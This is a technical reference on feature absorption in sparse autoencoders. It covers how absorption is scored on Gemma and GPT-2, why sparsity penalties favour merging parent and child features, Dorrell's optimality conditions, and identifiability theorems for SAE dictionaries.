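The mean and full scores disagree most in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025). The paper sets half of Gemma-2-2B's weights to zero, a compression technique called pruning, and compares SAEs on the pruned model. On the residual stream at layer 12, the original Gemma Scope SAE has a mean score of 0.106 and a full score of 0.102. An SAE trained from scratch on the pruned model has a mean score of 0.355, more than three times as high,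 but a full score of only 0.001.

The new SAE has an average of 2.4 main latents per letter, against 1.2 for the old one. This may be part of the explanation, because the full score can count a token only if all of the letter's main latents are silent on it. The comparison also needs care because Gupte and colleagues treat higher absorption scores as better in a figure caption, but in their appendix they define the mean score as the proportion of a feature that gets absorbed, which would make higher scores worse.

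The full score is more relevant to someone choosing an SAE as a detector, because it counts tokens on which the detector gives no signal at all. If the question is whether the dictionary has one clean direction per concept, a high mean score is evidence that it doesn't, even if every latent fires whenever it should. Chanin and colleagues draw a similar distinction and don't consider either kind of measure better in all cases.

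### How far to trust a rate

The F1 threshold of 0.03 separates splitting from absorption. It determines which latents are main latents, so it affects all three measures. If a main latent has perfect precision and a recall of 0.80, a second latent with perfect precision has to add about 5 points of recall to raise F1 by 0.03. If the second latent covers S-words that make up 6% of the tokens starting with S, it becomes a main latent, and the arrangement counts as harmless splitting. If those words make up only 4%, the same arrangement counts as absorption. Some cut-off is unavoidable, but the SAE may contain no sharp difference at that point.

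In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, positive or negative, so about a quarter of random directions would pass a cut-off of 0.025 by chance. This has little effect on the original rate, which depends mainly on the ablation, or on the full score, which depends mainly on the 40% share. It affects the mean score with its filters off more, because that score adds up the positive overlaps and never subtracts the negative ones. Chance overlaps alone would push this score up as L0 rises, because more latents are active. On Gemma-2-2B the score falls instead, so chance overlap can't be the main thing it measures there.

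The original rate requires that the model's answer depend on the absorbing latent. The newer scores drop this requirement to cover all layers. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, a probe may still find the first letter at the word's own token, although the model has already copied it elsewhere and no longer needs it there. A high score at that layer describes how the SAE divides up the information, but it is little evidence of how editing the latent would affect the model's answer. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues past layer 17, but they can't confirm this with ablations.

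Over repeated training runs, the standard deviation of the ordinary GPT-2 SAEs' first-letter scores ranges from almost zero to 5.4 percentage points. For the mean score on concept families, it reaches 18 points. If two SAEs, each trained once, have rates of 15% and 20%, the difference may be due only to chance. Scores also vary between letters. In the Gemma Scope SAE that Gupte and colleagues scored, the standard deviation across letters is as large as the mean, so a full score of 0.10 over 26 letters has a standard error of about 0.02. Karvonen and colleagues advise training several SAEs with L0 values from 20 to 200 and comparing whole curves.

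The first-letter tests draw on the model's vocabulary, where a rare word counts as much as a common one. An SAE probably learns a separate latent only for fairly common words, so absorbed words may make up a larger share of ordinary text than of the vocabulary. If so, a detector would miss a larger share of real occurrences than the measured absorption rate suggests. The concept-family tests partly avoid this problem because they use words as they occur in text.

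All three measures use the probe as ground truth, both for which tokens to include and for which direction represents the letter. A logistic probe learns whichever direction best separates S-words from other words. That direction may differ from the one the model uses to represent the letter, which would introduce an error into every $c_i$.

The probe also assumes that there is one correct "starts with S" direction, which is the point in dispute. In the family of dictionaries, the second atom is $f_2 + \delta f_1$ and the code for "short" is $(1-\delta,\,1)$. If the probe direction is $f_1$, the main latent supplies $1-\delta$ of it and the other latent supplies $\delta$, so the graded score for "short" is exactly $\delta$. The score correctly identifies which member of the family the SAE has learned. But all the members reconstruct the data perfectly, and the score does not show why training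 produced this one. A sparsity penalty could have pushed $\delta$ up to 1, or the data could have left $\delta$ undetermined and something incidental to training could have fixed it.

The trend with L0 on Gemma does not settle the cause either. It is consistent with the idea that sparsity pressure produces absorption, but L0 also changes how many main latents a letter has and how often they fail to fire when they should. An absorption rate can show how often absorption occurs in a given SAE, but finding out why requires changing the objective or the data and checking whether the rate changes.

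### Activations with known features

Researchers can avoid the probe by generating the activations themselves. They choose the feature directions, decide which features occur together, train an SAE on the summed features, and compare each encoder row and decoder column with the true directions. Absorption is then visible in the child's decoder column and the parent's encoder row.

Known features also let researchers check the measures themselves. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on four perpendicular features, one of them the child of another, and let the parent's strength vary a little. The child's latent absorbed the parent's direction. When both features had a strength of 1, the parent's latent fired at 0.22. When the parent's strength was 0.90, its latent fired at 0.12, and when the parent's strength was 0.75, its latent did not fire. The dictionary is the same in all three cases,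 but the original rule could count only the last as absorption. A graded score would count all three, and would be about 0.8 for the first if the reconstruction is close to exact.

In another test, the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent then fired at 0.67 when both features were present and at 1.00 when the parent was alone. Under the original rule, this would again count as no absorption, while a graded score would be about a third. These results support the view that the original rate is a lower bound, and that how much absorption it misses depends on how much the features' strengths vary and how often the child occurs without the parent.

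Dalili and Mahdavi built a larger artificial data set, with 256 features in 768 dimensions, each confined to a known subspace of 1 to 16 dimensions. With it, they counted how many atoms an SAE uses to represent one feature. The data set has no parent and child features, so researchers can use it to measure fragmentation but not absorption in the sense used here. Artificial data can show whether a measure responds to known absorption, but not how often a language model's own features have that structure. Researchers still need the probe for real activations.

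## Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Reconstruction error is the same whether the atoms for "starts with S" and "short" are separate or merged, so only the sparsity penalty can favour one arrangement over the other. Chanin and colleagues proved that the L1 penalty falls steadily as the atoms merge more completely. Two gaps in the proof affect how far it generalises.

### The cost along the family

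Let the parent $f_1$ and the child $f_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors. The parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and together with the child with probability $p_{11}$, and the child never occurs alone. Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE without biases, with two latents whose encoder rows $e_i$ and decoder columns $d_i$ depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

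At $\delta = 0$ the latents are separate, and at $\delta = 1$ the child's latent has fully absorbed the parent. When the parent occurs alone, the code is $(1, 0)$ and the output is $f_1$. When both occur, the first latent's activation is

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2)\big) = 1 - \delta,$$

the second latent's is 1, and the decoder gives

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

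Reconstruction is therefore perfect for every $\delta$. The expected L1 cost is 1 when the parent is alone and $2 - \delta$ when both are present, weighted by how often each happens:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_1 = p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}.$$

The slope in $\delta$ is $-p_{11}$, which is negative as long as the child ever occurs. Making the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ small does not preserve the separate latents, because increasing $\delta$ adds no reconstruction error to offset the lower penalty. For any $\lambda > 0$, the loss falls steadily to its minimum at $\delta = 1$.

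Suppose the parent occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. Then $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$, and the sparsity penalty falls from 0.30 with separate latents to 0.25 with full absorption.

The proof compares only members of this family, so some other dictionary might have a lower penalty than either end. It also lets the child's decoder column $d_2$ grow to length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which reaches 1.41 at full absorption. L1 SAEs usually don't allow this, and some of the drop from 0.30 to 0.25 might be due to the longer column rather than absorption.

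### The cheapest possible code

The calculations under this heading are this reference's own, and they close both gaps.

Start with the column length. If we shrink $d_2$ to unit length, the child's latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1 to supply the same vector. The cost when both features are present becomes

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which still falls all the way from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$, though less steeply. With the same probabilities as before, the expected cost at full absorption is $0.20 + 0.05\sqrt{2} = 0.271$. So the longer column accounted for about 40% of the apparent saving, and the remaining 60% is real.

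To compare the absorbed dictionary with every other one, suppose that some set of unit-length atoms reconstructs an input exactly, so that $x = \sum_i z_i d_i$ with no negative $z_i$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|x\| \le \sum_i z_i \|d_i\| = \sum_i z_i.$$

The L1 norm of an input's activations is therefore at least the input's length. The two are equal only if every active atom points in the direction of $x$, because atoms that point in different directions partly cancel each other, so reaching the same length takes more total activation.

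With the absorbed dictionary, whose atoms are $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, a single atom points exactly along each input. It meets the bound everywhere.

| Dictionary, with unit-length atoms | Cost of $f_1$ | Cost of $f_1+f_2$ | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ($\delta = 0$) | 1 | 2 | 0.300 |
| Halfway ($\delta = 0.5$) | 1 | 1.62 | 0.281 |
| Fully absorbed ($\delta = 1$) | 1 | 1.41 | 0.271 |
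| Lower bound for any dictionary | 1 | 1.41 | 0.271 |

Any dictionary that reconstructs these inputs perfectly has a sparsity penalty of at least 0.271, however many latents it has. With two latents, only the absorbed dictionary reaches this bound, because doing so requires an atom along $f_1$ for the input $f_1$ and an atom along $f_1+f_2$ for the input $f_1+f_2$, which uses both latents. An ordinary encoder can compute the required code, for example with the rows $f_1 - f_2$ and $\sqrt{2}\,f_2$.

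Biases don't change the answer. With a decoder bias $b$, the penalty on an input is at least its distance from $b$ instead of its length. But 75% of the inputs are at zero, so moving $b$ away from zero raises the total penalty on those by more than it could lower it on the other 25%.

Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, because the L1 penalty makes it worthwhile to accept a small error. Without biases, the argument covers this case as well. Whatever output $\hat{x}$ the SAE produces, its loss satisfies

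$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \;\ge\; \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|\hat{x}\|.$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $\hat{x}$ points along $x$ and is shorter than $x$ by $\lambda/2$. Only atoms along $x$ can reach this minimum. So for any $\lambda$ below 2, the absorbed dictionary still has the lowest loss, and its activations are slightly smaller.

A penalty on L0 also favours full absorption, but it does not reward partial absorption. The expected number of active latents is 0.30 for every $\delta$ below 1 and drops to 0.25 only at $\delta = 1$, where the parent's latent switches off when the child feature is present.

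### Why a hierarchy is a special case

With two latents, the penalty does not merge every pair of features that sometimes occur together, even though the length bound applies to any data. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ occur independently, the inputs point along $f_1$, $f_2$ or $f_1 + f_2$, and two latents can't have an atom along each. If one atom is along $f_1 + f_2$ and the other along $f_1$, no non-negative code can reconstruct $f_2$ when it occurs alone.

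When the two features are independent, the separate atoms $f_1$ and $f_2$ give the smallest penalty of any exact solution. With any two atoms that can reconstruct both features, the penalty is at least 1 for each feature. There is only one way to write a vector in the plane as a combination of two such atoms, so the penalty for $f_1+f_2$ is the sum of the penalties for $f_1$ and $f_2$, and is at least 2. Only the atoms $f_1$ and $f_2$ achieve all three minimums. The same penalty leads to the merged dictionary when the features are a parent and child.

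When the features form a hierarchy, no input points in the direction $f_2$. The inputs then have only two directions, so an SAE with two latents can have an atom for each.

With a third latent, the penalty no longer favors using only $f_1$ and $f_2$ as atoms, even for the independent pair. Adding an atom along $f_1+f_2$ meets the bound on all three inputs. If the features occur independently on 25% and 5% of inputs, the expected penalty falls from 0.300 to 0.293. The reduction is small because the features rarely occur together, but the penalty still favors the extra atom if the latent has no better use.

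Till (2024) made this argument about combinations in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, before Chanin and colleagues described absorption. Till's example has three features and three latents. Two of the features are common and often occur together in roughly fixed proportions, and the third is rare. We would like one latent for each feature, but the SAE might instead learn one for each common feature and one for their combination, leaving none for the rare feature. The SAE then fails to reconstruct the rare feature, but it uses less activation every time the common pair occurs.

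Which arrangement has the lower loss depends on the frequencies and on $\lambda$. Till gives no numbers, but for perpendicular features of unit strength and $\lambda = 0.1$, the pair would have to occur about 16 times as often as the rare feature. That ratio is high for two particular features, but perhaps not for a language model, where some features are thousands of times as common as others.

Till also noticed that the latents for the single features would need inhibitory encoder weights to keep them from firing on the combination, since otherwise the sparsity penalty would not fall. The term $-\delta f_2$ in the row $f_1 - \delta f_2$ is such a weight.

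Till was not convinced that adding latents or lowering $\lambda$ would solve the problem. Extra latents might represent further combinations, such as the same two features in different proportions, before one represents the rare feature on its own. Lowering $\lambda$ weakens the incentive to merge features, but it also weakens the incentive to learn a sparse code at all, and Till doubted that there is a good value in between.

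The argument was used mainly to explain feature splitting. In early work at Anthropic, an SAE with 512 latents had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. An SAE with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. The researchers suggested that wider SAEs were getting closer to the model's own, very fine-grained features. On Till's account, the model may simply have a feature for "the" and separate features for the topics, and the wider SAE has room for more of their combinations. A few weeks later, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) tested the idea on artificial data with two hidden dimensions and found that SAEs did learn composed features.

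*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) extends the same reasoning to a dictionary with unlimited latents. Whenever two different atoms are active on an input, a new atom along that input could replace both with a lower L1 penalty. The optimal dictionary therefore uses at most one latent per input. It needs one latent for each distinct direction in which the data lie, as seen from the decoder bias. Inputs within a distance $\lambda$ of the bias need no latent (Dorrell's penalty term has an extra factor of 2, so this $\lambda$ is half of the one used above). A language model's activations point in an enormous number of directions, so splitting would continue as more latents were added.

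In these cases, a combination of independent features uses up a latent that could have represented something else, whereas when a child's latent absorbs its parent, the SAE needs no extra latent and loses no accuracy. Hierarchical data are therefore the most vulnerable, but the same incentive applies much more broadly.

### Trying it on artificial features

To test whether training finds the solution with the lower sparsity penalty, Chanin and colleagues generated activations from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 coefficient of 0.00003 on 100 million of these activations.

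When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each of the four with its own latent, whose encoder and decoder directions closely matched the feature. Chanin and colleagues then made one of the 5% features a child of the 25% feature, without changing how often either occurred. The child's decoder column now pointed along the sum of parent and child, and the parent's encoder row gained a negative component along the child. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. The other two latents stayed the same.

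Only the co-occurrence differed between the two runs, so the hierarchy must have caused the change. The L1 penalty also predicts both outcomes. The rule that penalties add extends from two atoms to four, and under it each learned dictionary has the lowest penalty of any that reconstructs the data exactly. Because both runs used a penalty, the comparison shows that a penalty without a hierarchy doesn't produce absorption in this setting, but not what a hierarchy would do without a penalty. For that we have only the calculation, in which reconstruction doesn't determine $\delta$.

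#### When the parent's strength varies

Feature strengths in a language model are unlikely to be constant, but a merged atom has a fixed ratio of parent to child, so one latent can't reproduce inputs with a different ratio. Chanin and colleagues found partial absorption when the parent's strength varied. They attribute it to this mismatch, with the parent's latent firing weakly to add back whatever the merged atom failed to supply.

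With both features at strength 1, the child's latent fired at 1.27 and the parent's at 0.22, so the merged atom must have supplied the other 0.78 units of the parent. When the parent was weaker, the merged atom still supplied about the same amount, and the parent's latent fired less or not at all. The child's latent has therefore absorbed the part of the parent that is nearly always present, and the parent's latent represents the rest.

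This arrangement has a low L1 penalty. When both features are at full strength, its total activation is 1.49, compared with 2 for separate latents and a minimum of 1.41. It would do less well under an L0 penalty, which counts a small correction the same as a large activation.

#### When the child sometimes occurs alone

In the run where the child occurred alone 5% of the time, exact reconstruction with one latent per feature required separate atoms. The SAE still partially absorbed the parent. The child's atom contained some of the parent's direction, so the SAE reconstructed the child slightly wrongly when it occurred alone.

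A rough calculation suggests why training doesn't settle on the separate atoms. If the child's atom is tilted by a small angle $t$ towards the parent, the L1 norm falls by about $t$ when both features are present, and the squared error rises by about $t^2$ when the child is alone. For a small enough tilt, $\lambda t$ is larger than $t^2$, so some absorption lowers the loss even though it harms reconstruction. The best amount increases with $\lambda$ and decreases as the child occurs alone more often. Exceptions to a hierarchy should therefore weaken absorption gradually, and a few cases of a child without its parent won't prevent it. This matters for language models, because few of their features are likely to form perfect hierarchies.

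#### Without an L1 term

One might hope to avoid all this by dropping L1, as newer designs do. Chanin and colleagues tested a BatchTopK SAE on 12 perpendicular features. The parent occurred on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the other ten features on 15% of inputs independently. With an average of $k = 2$ active latents per input, the SAE absorbed the parent just as clearly. (A figure caption gives $k = 12$, which must be a slip, since it would allow a latent for every feature on every input.)

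Absorption leaves more of the budget for other features. With these probabilities, separate latents require an average of $0.40 + 0.24 + 10 \times 0.15 = 2.14$ active latents per input, which exceeds the budget of $k = 2$. Full absorption requires only 1.90. The SAE can therefore reconstruct everything within the budget only if it absorbs the parent.

The same arithmetic shows a limit of the experiment. If $k$ were 3, the SAE could use separate latents, and every $\delta$ would again give perfect reconstruction. The BatchTopK loss has no other term that could distinguish these values of $\delta$, so the objective would not determine how much the SAE absorbs.

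*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) studies this dependence on the budget more generally. When a BatchTopK SAE's L0 is too low, it mixes correlated features to improve reconstruction, the same incentive as in the 12-feature example. SAEs with too high an L0 also end up with mixed features, through degenerate solutions. The paper presents a method for finding the right L0, which recovers the true value in toy models, and concludes that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

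### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Toy data don't show whether the same pressure operates when thousands of overlapping features compete. Dorrell studies this question without assuming anything about how the data were generated. He takes the L1 loss with unit-length atoms and non-negative codes, sets each input's code to minimise the loss, and asks which dictionaries are local minima, meaning no small change to them would lower the loss.

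His condition is easiest to understand through a small change to two latents, $a$ and $b$, whose atoms meet at an angle $\theta$. If we add a small multiple $\epsilon$ of $a$'s atom to $b$'s atom and reduce $a$'s activation by $\epsilon z_b$ on every input, the reconstruction stays the same. This change is a small step of absorption, with $a$ as the parent.

The step lowers $a$'s average activation by $\epsilon\,\mathrm{mean}(z_b)$. It also makes $b$'s atom slightly longer, and rescaling the atom to unit length raises $b$'s average activation by $\epsilon\cos\theta\,\mathrm{mean}(z_b)$. The sum of the two average activations therefore falls by $\epsilon(1-\cos\theta)\,\mathrm{mean}(z_b)$, which is positive unless the atoms point in the same direction.

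The difficulty comes on inputs where $b$ fires and $a$ is already off, since $a$ would have to go negative. The remedy is to raise $a$'s activation on all inputs by just enough to prevent this and let the decoder bias cancel the addition. That costs $\epsilon$ times the largest value of $z_b$ among the inputs where $a$ is off. The dictionary can be a local minimum only if this cost is at least as large as the saving:

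$$(1 - \cos\theta)\,\mathrm{mean}(z_b) \;\le\; \max_{x:\, z_a(x) = 0} z_b(x).$$

Dorrell's general condition covers all latents at once. Divide each latent's activation by its average, $u_j(x) = z_j(x)/\mathrm{mean}(z_j)$, and let $\theta_{aj}$ be the angle between the atoms of $a$ and $j$. Then, for every latent $a$,

$$\big(1-\cos\theta_{a1},\,\ldots,\,1-\cos\theta_{an}\big) \in \mathrm{conv}\,\{\,u(x) : z_a(x) = 0\,\}.$$

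The right-hand side is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the scaled codes on inputs where $a$ is off. Loosely, the other latents must still vary widely when $a$ is off.

Let $a$ be a latent for "dog" and $b$ a latent for "labrador" that fires only when $a$ does. The maximum in the condition for pairs is then zero, so optimality would require $\cos\theta = 1$, which would make the two atoms identical. Two latents in a strict hierarchy therefore can't be part of an optimal dictionary, whatever the angle between them. This generalises the result of Chanin and colleagues, which assumed perpendicular features and considered only a single family of alternatives.

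Splitting and absorption can both satisfy the condition. With splitting, the general latent disappears and each kind of dog has its own. With absorption, the "dog" latent stays but fires only for dogs that have no latent of their own. In both cases, the latents no longer fire together, and Dorrell shows that mutually exclusive latents with perpendicular atoms satisfy the condition as long as all of them are sometimes off. He describes absorption as splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". The L1 objective does not distinguish between the two, although the difference matters to someone interpreting the latents.

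#### The test on GPT-2 Small

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained with an L1 penalty on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. He used about 65,000 tokens of OpenWebText, the collection of web pages on which the SAE was trained. About 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of these tokens, and none of their 14 million ordered pairs violated the condition. When he lowered the cut-off to 0.2%, he found no violations in 77 million pairs. A partial search over sets of up to 100 latents also found none.

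To check that the test could detect violations, he also applied the SAE to data for which it was not optimised. Activations from layer 6 produced 22 violating pairs and those from layer 4 produced 146, all of them strict hierarchies. The neighbouring layers 7 and 9 produced none. He also used layer-8 activations from other text. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but German and French Wikipedia and computer code did.

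The French case shows how such a violation arises. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On French Wikipedia it fires almost everywhere, so a latent for "as" and "like" fires only where the foreign-word latent does. On the original English text, the grammar latents in pairs like this one fired almost exclusively when the foreign-word latent was off. The French text created a hierarchy that was absent from the SAE's training data.

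These results fit the theory well. The SAE's latents contain no strict hierarchies where it was trained, but they contain some where it wasn't. However, absorption is only one possible reason for the absence. Splitting would also remove hierarchies, and some pairs of features may never have formed one. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't check whether a child's atom contains its parent's direction.

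The test is also lenient because its condition depends on a maximum, so one token on which the child fires without the parent can be enough for a pair to pass. The frequency cut-offs exclude the latents for which absorption is best documented. The word "short" makes up far less than 0.2% of ordinary English text, so a latent like the one Chanin and colleagues studied would not have been compared.

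#### Children without a latent

Dorrell derives a related condition for concepts that have no latent and end up in the reconstruction error. This condition again singles out hierarchies. If the dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent, an optimal "dog" atom must include part of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

Suppose the SAE in the two-feature example has a single latent for both kinds of input. If the parent is on for 25% of inputs and the child for 5%, the decoder column with the lowest squared error tilts about 13 degrees from the parent towards the child, even without a sparsity penalty. A narrow SAE mixes the child into the parent's decoder column because this improves reconstruction, whereas a wider one mixes the parent into the child's column because this reduces activation. A decoder column that combines two features is therefore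 not by itself evidence of absorption, and one has to check which latent contains the mixture.

#### From the ideal code to a trained SAE

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for optimality, so a dictionary that satisfies them all may still be far from the best. They also don't determine which permitted arrangement training will reach, so we can't use them to predict how much of a given hierarchy an SAE will absorb and how much it will split.

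Dorrell's analysis also assumes the best possible code for every input, while an ordinary SAE's encoder computes its code in one step, with one linear map and a ReLU. The encoder can still compute the best code for a single perpendicular parent and child, because the row $f_1 - f_2$ switches the parent's latent off exactly when it should. An encoder that had to reuse the decoder's directions couldn't do this, since a row along $f_1$ gives the same activation whether or not the child is present. With thousands of overlapping atoms, even an unrestricted encoder generally can't compute the best code, so a trained SAE can fall short of the theoretical optimum.

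## When the data do not fix a unique set of features

A sparsity penalty can determine whether an autoencoder learns separate or merged atoms only because both reconstruct the activations equally well. The second explanation of absorption starts from the fact that the activations alone do not determine the features. Researchers call such a problem non-identifiable, but they use the term for at least three different claims, only two of which hold in the simplest case of one parent and one child feature.

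The worked examples below, and the checks of each theorem against a parent and child, are this reference's own.

### Three claims under one word

The weakest claim is that reconstruction alone does not determine a unique dictionary. For the parent $f_1$ and the child $f_2$, the possible dictionaries extend beyond the earlier family that runs from separate to merged atoms. The only inputs are $f_1$, at 0 degrees in the plane, and $f_1+f_2$, at 45 degrees. Two atoms can reconstruct both inputs with non-negative activations whenever both inputs lie in the wedge between the atoms. Separate atoms, at 0 and 90 degrees, and merged atoms, at 0 and 45 degrees, meet this condition, but so do atoms at −20 and 120 degrees.

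Suppose we also require that one latent fire alone when the parent is alone. Then one atom must lie along $f_1$, but the other is still free. If the parent has strength $a_1$ and the child strength $a_2$,

$$a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 = (a_1 - \delta a_2)\,f_1 + a_2\,(f_2 + \delta f_1).$$

The right-hand side is a valid code as long as $\delta$ does not exceed $a_1/a_2$ on any input. $\delta$ can also be negative, in which case the parent's latent fires more strongly on "short" than on other S-words. So the data define the child only up to an added multiple of the parent. Varying the strengths lowers the upper limit on $\delta$, which reaches zero when the child sometimes occurs with almost no parent, but it does not remove this freedom.

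A stronger claim is that the full training objective, including the penalty, has several equally good solutions, or several places where training can settle. This is false for two latents and an L1 penalty, because full absorption is the only optimum. It is true of a BatchTopK SAE with more latents than it needs, whose loss is zero for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. Whether the objective has a unique solution therefore depends on the SAE's design and budget, even when the data stay the same.

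The third claim is that activations cannot reveal which concepts the model uses. Two language models could produce the same activations, $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$, in different ways. One might write "starts with S" and the rest of "short" into the activation in separate steps, while the other stores a single vector for "short" that overlaps with its direction for "starts with S". A procedure given only activations must return the same dictionary for both models, so it is wrong about at least one of them. No new penalty can fix this, because telling the models apart requires other evidence, such as their weights or their responses to edited activations.

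### When a known dictionary gives unique codes

Researchers in signal processing studied uniqueness long before SAEs existed. The easier half of the problem is determining whether each input has only one sparse code when the dictionary is known. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, list three conditions for the code to be unique.

The *spark* of a dictionary $D$ is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms:

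$$\mathrm{spark}(D) = \min\{\|z\|_0 : Dz = 0,\ z \ne 0\}.$$

If the spark of $D$ exceeds $2m$, no input has two different codes with at most $m$ active latents each. Suppose two such codes satisfy $Dz = Dz'$. Then $D(z-z')=0$, and $z-z'$ has at most $2m$ nonzero entries. Any $2m$ columns of $D$ are linearly independent, so $z = z'$.

The dictionary with the three atoms $f_1$, $f_2$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ has a spark of 3, because any two atoms are linearly independent but all three are not. Codes with one active latent are unique because that requires only a spark above 2, but uniqueness for codes with up to two active latents would require a spark above 4. For example, "short" has the codes $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, \sqrt{2})$.

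Nobody can compute the spark of a large dictionary in reasonable time, so people fall back on *mutual coherence*, the largest absolute cosine between two atoms:

$$\mu(D) = \max_{i \ne j} |d_i \cdot d_j|.$$

A small coherence keeps every set of $2m$ atoms independent, and hence the codes unique, if

$$\mu\,(2m-1) < 1.$$

Wang and colleagues print $m-1$ where this formula has $2m-1$, but their weaker condition does not guarantee a unique code. The three-atom dictionary has a coherence of 0.71, which meets their condition for $m=2$, yet "short" has two codes.

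Realistic SAEs cannot meet the correct condition. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, on activations with 768 dimensions. With $m=40$, the coherence must be below 1/79, or about 0.013. But the squared cosines among $K$ unit vectors in $N$ dimensions average at least $(K-N)/(N(K-1))$, so any dictionary of this size has a coherence of at least about 0.033. Coherence could therefore guarantee unique codes here for at most 15 active latents. The codes with 40 active latents may still be unique, but coherence can't establish whether they are.

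The *restricted isometry property* (RIP) is less crude. It requires the dictionary roughly to preserve the length of sparse codes:

$$(1-\eta)\,\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\eta)\,\|z\|^2.$$

If this holds with $\eta < 1$ for every $z$ with up to $2m$ nonzero entries, codes with $m$ active latents are unique. The condition also covers imperfect reconstruction, because two such codes whose outputs differ by a distance $r$ can differ by at most $r/\sqrt{1-\eta}$. For a dictionary of two atoms, $\eta$ is the absolute cosine between them, which is 0 for separate atoms and 0.71 for merged ones.

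Both values are below 1, so the separate dictionary and the merged one each determine their own codes. The problem with using these conditions against absorption is that they give no basis for choosing between the two dictionaries.

Wang and colleagues study SAEs that rank their latents in a fixed order. Their recovery theorem states that these SAEs recover the true atoms exactly, in order of frequency, whenever the true dictionary has a spark above $2m$. The proof infers that the dictionary is unique from the spark condition alone. This inference fails for a parent and child, since both dictionaries give unique codes and reconstruct the data exactly. The theorem needs a further assumption about which atoms occur together.

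Their artificial data do mix the atoms freely, with 100 random atoms in 80 dimensions and five active on each input. The atoms of an ordinary SAE had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with their matched true atoms, compared with 0.81 for the ordered SAE. The ordinary SAE also had more than three times the reconstruction error of the ordered one. So training may not find the true dictionary even when it is unique.

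### Uniqueness across training runs

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability by comparing independent training runs. Their definition requires only that some tolerances exist, and large enough tolerances always exist. The substantive results are their theorems, which give conditions under which the tolerances can be small.

Their negative theorem shows that agreement on the dictionary is not enough. They construct a dictionary with two perpendicular atoms $e_1$ and $e_2$ and two more in the same plane,

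$$\frac{e_1 + \kappa e_2}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\kappa e_1 + e_2}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

Both pairs span the plane, so every vector in the plane has a code in each pair. For any encoder, we can build another that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. For example, when $\kappa = 0.5$, the input $e_1+e_2$ has the code $(1, 1)$ in the perpendicular pair and $(0.75, 0.75)$ in the other.

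Training a TopK SAE with $k=2$ does not favor either code, but an L1 penalty would favor the second. The theorem also allows negative activations. ReLU rules these out, so under ReLU the ambiguity would affect only inputs in the narrower wedge between the two added atoms. Nelson and colleagues built the dictionary to produce this ambiguity, so the result shows that it can occur, but not that trained SAEs learn dictionaries like this.

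#### What makes the runs agree

The positive theorem replaces RIP with a condition that can be measured. RIP must hold for every possible combination of atoms, and there are far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues instead use approximate RIP, which only covers combinations that the data produce. For any two inputs, the combined set of atoms whose latents are active on either input must satisfy the inequality.

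Two further assumptions concern the codes. *Sufficient diversity* says that when a given set of latents is active, their strengths vary freely enough to fill a region of positive volume. *Sufficient richness* says, in its main part, that for every latent $i$ there are two inputs whose active sets $S$ and $S'$ have only that latent in common:

$$S \cap S' = \{i\}.$$

If two SAEs meet these conditions and reconstruct almost every input to within a small error $\epsilon$, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, and the difference between them goes to zero as $\epsilon$ does.

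The proof is geometric. Each set of active latents spans a flat patch of activation space. Because the strengths fill out the whole patch, the other SAE can reconstruct those inputs only if it has nearly the same patch. Two patches whose active sets share only latent $i$ meet in the line along atom $i$, much as two planes meet in a line. The corresponding patches of the other SAE must meet in nearly the same line, so that SAE has nearly the same atom. Once all the atoms match, approximate RIP implies that the codes match too.

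The error must be very small for this guarantee to hold. With 40 active latents and inputs of unit length, the bound in the proof requires an error below about 0.7% of the input's length, even if the active atoms are perpendicular. The TopK SAE that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M has a mean squared error of 0.166 on such inputs, so a typical error is about 41% of the length. Runs might agree under much looser conditions, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will for an SAE with this much error.

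Nelson and colleagues corrected the theorem after a conference had accepted the paper. While translating the proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, they discovered that the original diversity assumption was too weak. It ensured varied inputs on a patch of one SAE, but the proof needs varied inputs that also lie in the same patch of the other SAE. The positive-volume condition fixes this, although they have not formalised the step from that condition to the shared patch. They also found that the part of richness the proof uses is the pairs of inputs that share exactly one latent.

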